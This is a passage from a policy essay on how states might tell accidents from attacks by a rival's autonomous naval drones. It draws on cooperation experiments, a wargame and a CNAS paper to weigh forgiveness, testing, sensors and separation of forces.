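When players could see that a defection was an accident, they cooperated about as much as players who never suffered accidents, even though accidents were as frequent as before. Halving the error rate worked equally well. Either change can therefore be enough to sustain cooperation, at least in games that last about eight rounds on average and among people who are already willing to overlook a first offence.

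When the reward for cooperation was lower, showing players each other's intentions raised cooperation from 32 to 60 per cent. But about 15 per cent of players in that version followed a strategy that counted accidental defections as defections, even though they could see that the other player had meant to cooperate. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked ending up with less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect revenge and attack first. A government that has lost a ship could have both motives.

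The laboratory computer revealed intentions truthfully, but a navy cannot give its neighbour that guarantee. At most, it could tell the neighbour how its drones tend to fail, or state its intentions and hope to be believed. Such statements are a poor substitute for a guarantee. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players could announce what they meant to do, but this raised cooperation only when the rewards for cooperating were already high.

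A wargame gives the argument less support. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Some received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, while the others were told this was unknown. In the first round, both groups chose a similar mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures, with no statistically significant difference between them. If knowing more about a rival's AI makes people calmer, the group with the estimate should have responded more calmly.

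This result is limited evidence for two reasons. With about 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a huge difference, such as a quarter of one group choosing a measure and three-quarters of the other. The estimate also covered how much AI the rival had, not how its weapons fail, and no weapon in the game malfunctioned, so players had no accident to recognise. The players who knew nothing about the rival's AI did want to know more, believing that clarity on both sides would make the crisis more stable. This is what we would expect if the argument were right, but it doesn't prove that the information would have changed their decisions.

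### What a more reliable rival costs

Horowitz and Scharre concede in the CNAS paper that better testing would also make a rival's weapons more effective. They leave open whether a state has more to fear from a rival's AI weapons when they work or when they are prone to accidents.

The answer depends heavily on how likely a deliberate war is. Take the invented malfunction rates from the earlier illustration, and suppose that each malfunction sinks two warships. If the owner cuts malfunctions from 0.08 to 0.008 a year, the neighbour loses 0.144 fewer ships a year on average. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that the rival will start a war on purpose, the neighbour breaks even when the improved drones would sink about 14 more of its ships in that war than the old ones. With a 10 per cent chance of war, it breaks even at between one and two extra ships.

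A second tenfold improvement, from 0.008 to 0.0008, is worth far less to the neighbour. It spares only 0.0144 ships a year, so even with a 1 per cent chance of war, the break-even point is again between one and two ships. A state has the most to gain when a hostile rival corrects gross faults, and little or nothing to gain from helping the rival perfect a weapon that seldom fails. (The sums count only ships lost to accidents. They leave out retaliation, which partial reliability can make more frequent.)

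Better testing may not reduce accidents. A navy with a more accurate classifier can use it to fire on fewer harmless ships, or it can let its drones fire on weaker evidence and catch more raiders with the same number of mistakes. If it worries more about raiders than about alarming its neighbour, it will be tempted to let the drones fire on weaker evidence. The neighbour would then face a deadlier weapon that malfunctions as often as before.

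A neighbour would like the drones' owner to do more testing on harmless traffic, which teaches the drones to hold fire. Tests on realistic raids mostly teach them to hit their targets. The neighbour could offer recordings of its own warships in innocent passage to train on, but these recordings would also help the drones find those warships in a war. Sharing only the outlines of a testing programme, as the CNAS paper suggests, would reveal less, but it would probably improve the rival's drones less too.

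The owner has its own reasons not to be predictable. Enemies could exploit any weakness it disclosed, for example by sending cheap decoys until the drones ran out of missiles. The owner may also benefit from uncertainty. Foreign captains who don't know what will make the drones fire will stay well away, so the drones will keep intruders out without firing. Once the owner publishes a rule, captains can come as close as the rule allows.

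That last worry is weaker than it looks, because an owner who wants to keep ships away needs them to know where not to go. The CNAS paper compares the owner to a driver who announces which side of the road he will use, which benefits him as well as other drivers. The paper also describes a case where predictable behavior broke down. The old rules of naval war required a submarine to surface before it attacked a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire, and the rules collapsed in the First World War. Navies will keep to a predictable pattern only while they don't lose many vessels by doing so.

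An owner could limit the risk that enemies would exploit its drones' known weaknesses by depositing a sealed description of them with a neutral state, which would open it only after an attack. The neighbour could then compare the attack with a description that the owner wrote before it had anything to excuse. But a navy that knew a fault well enough to describe it would have to explain why it had not repaired the drones. The description would also leave out any faults that nobody had discovered.

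### Changing one's own conduct

The neighbour can reduce the danger on its own by retaliating more slowly, improving its sensors, or keeping its forces further from the drones. These measures have a clear advantage over better testing by the rival, because they don't make the rival's weapons more effective in a war.

A state that retaliates more slowly imitates the patient players in the experiments, but waiting to see whether the attack is repeated gives it limited information. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of deliberate attackers would strike again within a month, but only 10 per cent of malfunctions would recur, because most owners would ground the drones. If the probability of intent was initially 0.71, a month without another attack lowers it only to 0.58, and a neighbour with a threshold of 0.5 would still retaliate. A second attack within the month would instead raise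 the probability from 0.71 to 0.93.

The delay is more useful for the other information a state can gather in the meantime, such as the drones' logs, an intercepted conversation between confused admirals, or an ally's opinion. Waiting also does little to weaken deterrence if the rival expects to be punished eventually, unless the rival can achieve its goal before the state responds. If the rival sank the two ships in order to seize an island, waiting a month would let it take the island.

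Better sensors help with a different part of the problem. Ships could carry recorders that float free if the ship sinks, so that their government could establish exactly what the ship was doing when the drones fired. More satellites and listening posts would make it easier to see whether the rival had prepared for war. In the CSIS games, players who had the estimate of the rival's AI widely supported sending more surveillance into the region, but they recognized that the rival's automated warning system might mistake it for preparation to attack. Sensors on a state's own ships, or already in place before the crisis, avoid most of this risk.

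The simplest precaution is to keep forces apart. If the neighbour sends half as many warships past the drones, it can expect about half as many accidents, however good or bad the drones' software is. Two drone fleets that never meet can't set off a chain of sonar, jamming and missiles. Horowitz and Scharre propose in the CNAS paper that states agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, but they admit that the most dangerous areas tend to be disputed. Staying out of disputed waters can look like giving up a claim to them.

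The measures work better when a rival's errors are recognisable. If a state can't tell an accident from an attack, it has to forgive blindly, and it must limit its forgiveness so that the rival doesn't gain from real attacks. Knowing how the rival's drones fail lets the state forgive only the attacks that fit the pattern, which brings more peace for the same risk.

### Where forgiveness is too dangerous

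The case for patience assumes that a state can survive its losses. Findings from one set of payoffs may not apply to another, according to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, which cites an experiment with seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent. Cooperation was lowest in a version where mutual cooperation earned 1 point and mutual defection lost 1, but a player who defected against a cooperator won 50 and the cooperator lost 50.

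With those payoffs, an attacker gains 49 points from a single attack and loses 51 from a single retaliation. By the same reasoning as before, a player can safely forgive only about 4 per cent of attacks instead of a third, so feuds last much longer. If both players forgive 4 per cent and each errs in 1 per cent of rounds, they average 0.66 points out of a possible 1, compared with 0.95 if each errs in only 0.1 per cent.

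So reliability matters most where the stakes are too high for much forgiveness. When weapons failed a tenth as often, forgiving players gained almost nothing under ordinary payoffs but recovered most of their losses under harsh ones. A neighbour can safely overlook a drone that jams its sonar or shoots at an empty barge, but not the loss of a submarine that carries its nuclear missiles. With weapons like the drone, it would gain more from knowing how they fail than from their failing less often.

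Public anger could also push a government to retaliate for an accident. If a rival's drone sank a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, the neighbour's government might believe the owner's explanation, but the survey about the collision of two planes suggests that its voters might still want the drones' base destroyed. The government would avoid having to choose between attacking the base and defying its voters only if the drone had not fired. When weapons can kill on such a scale, the neighbour has good reason to want its rival's engineers to make them more reliable, even if that means facing a more capable navy.
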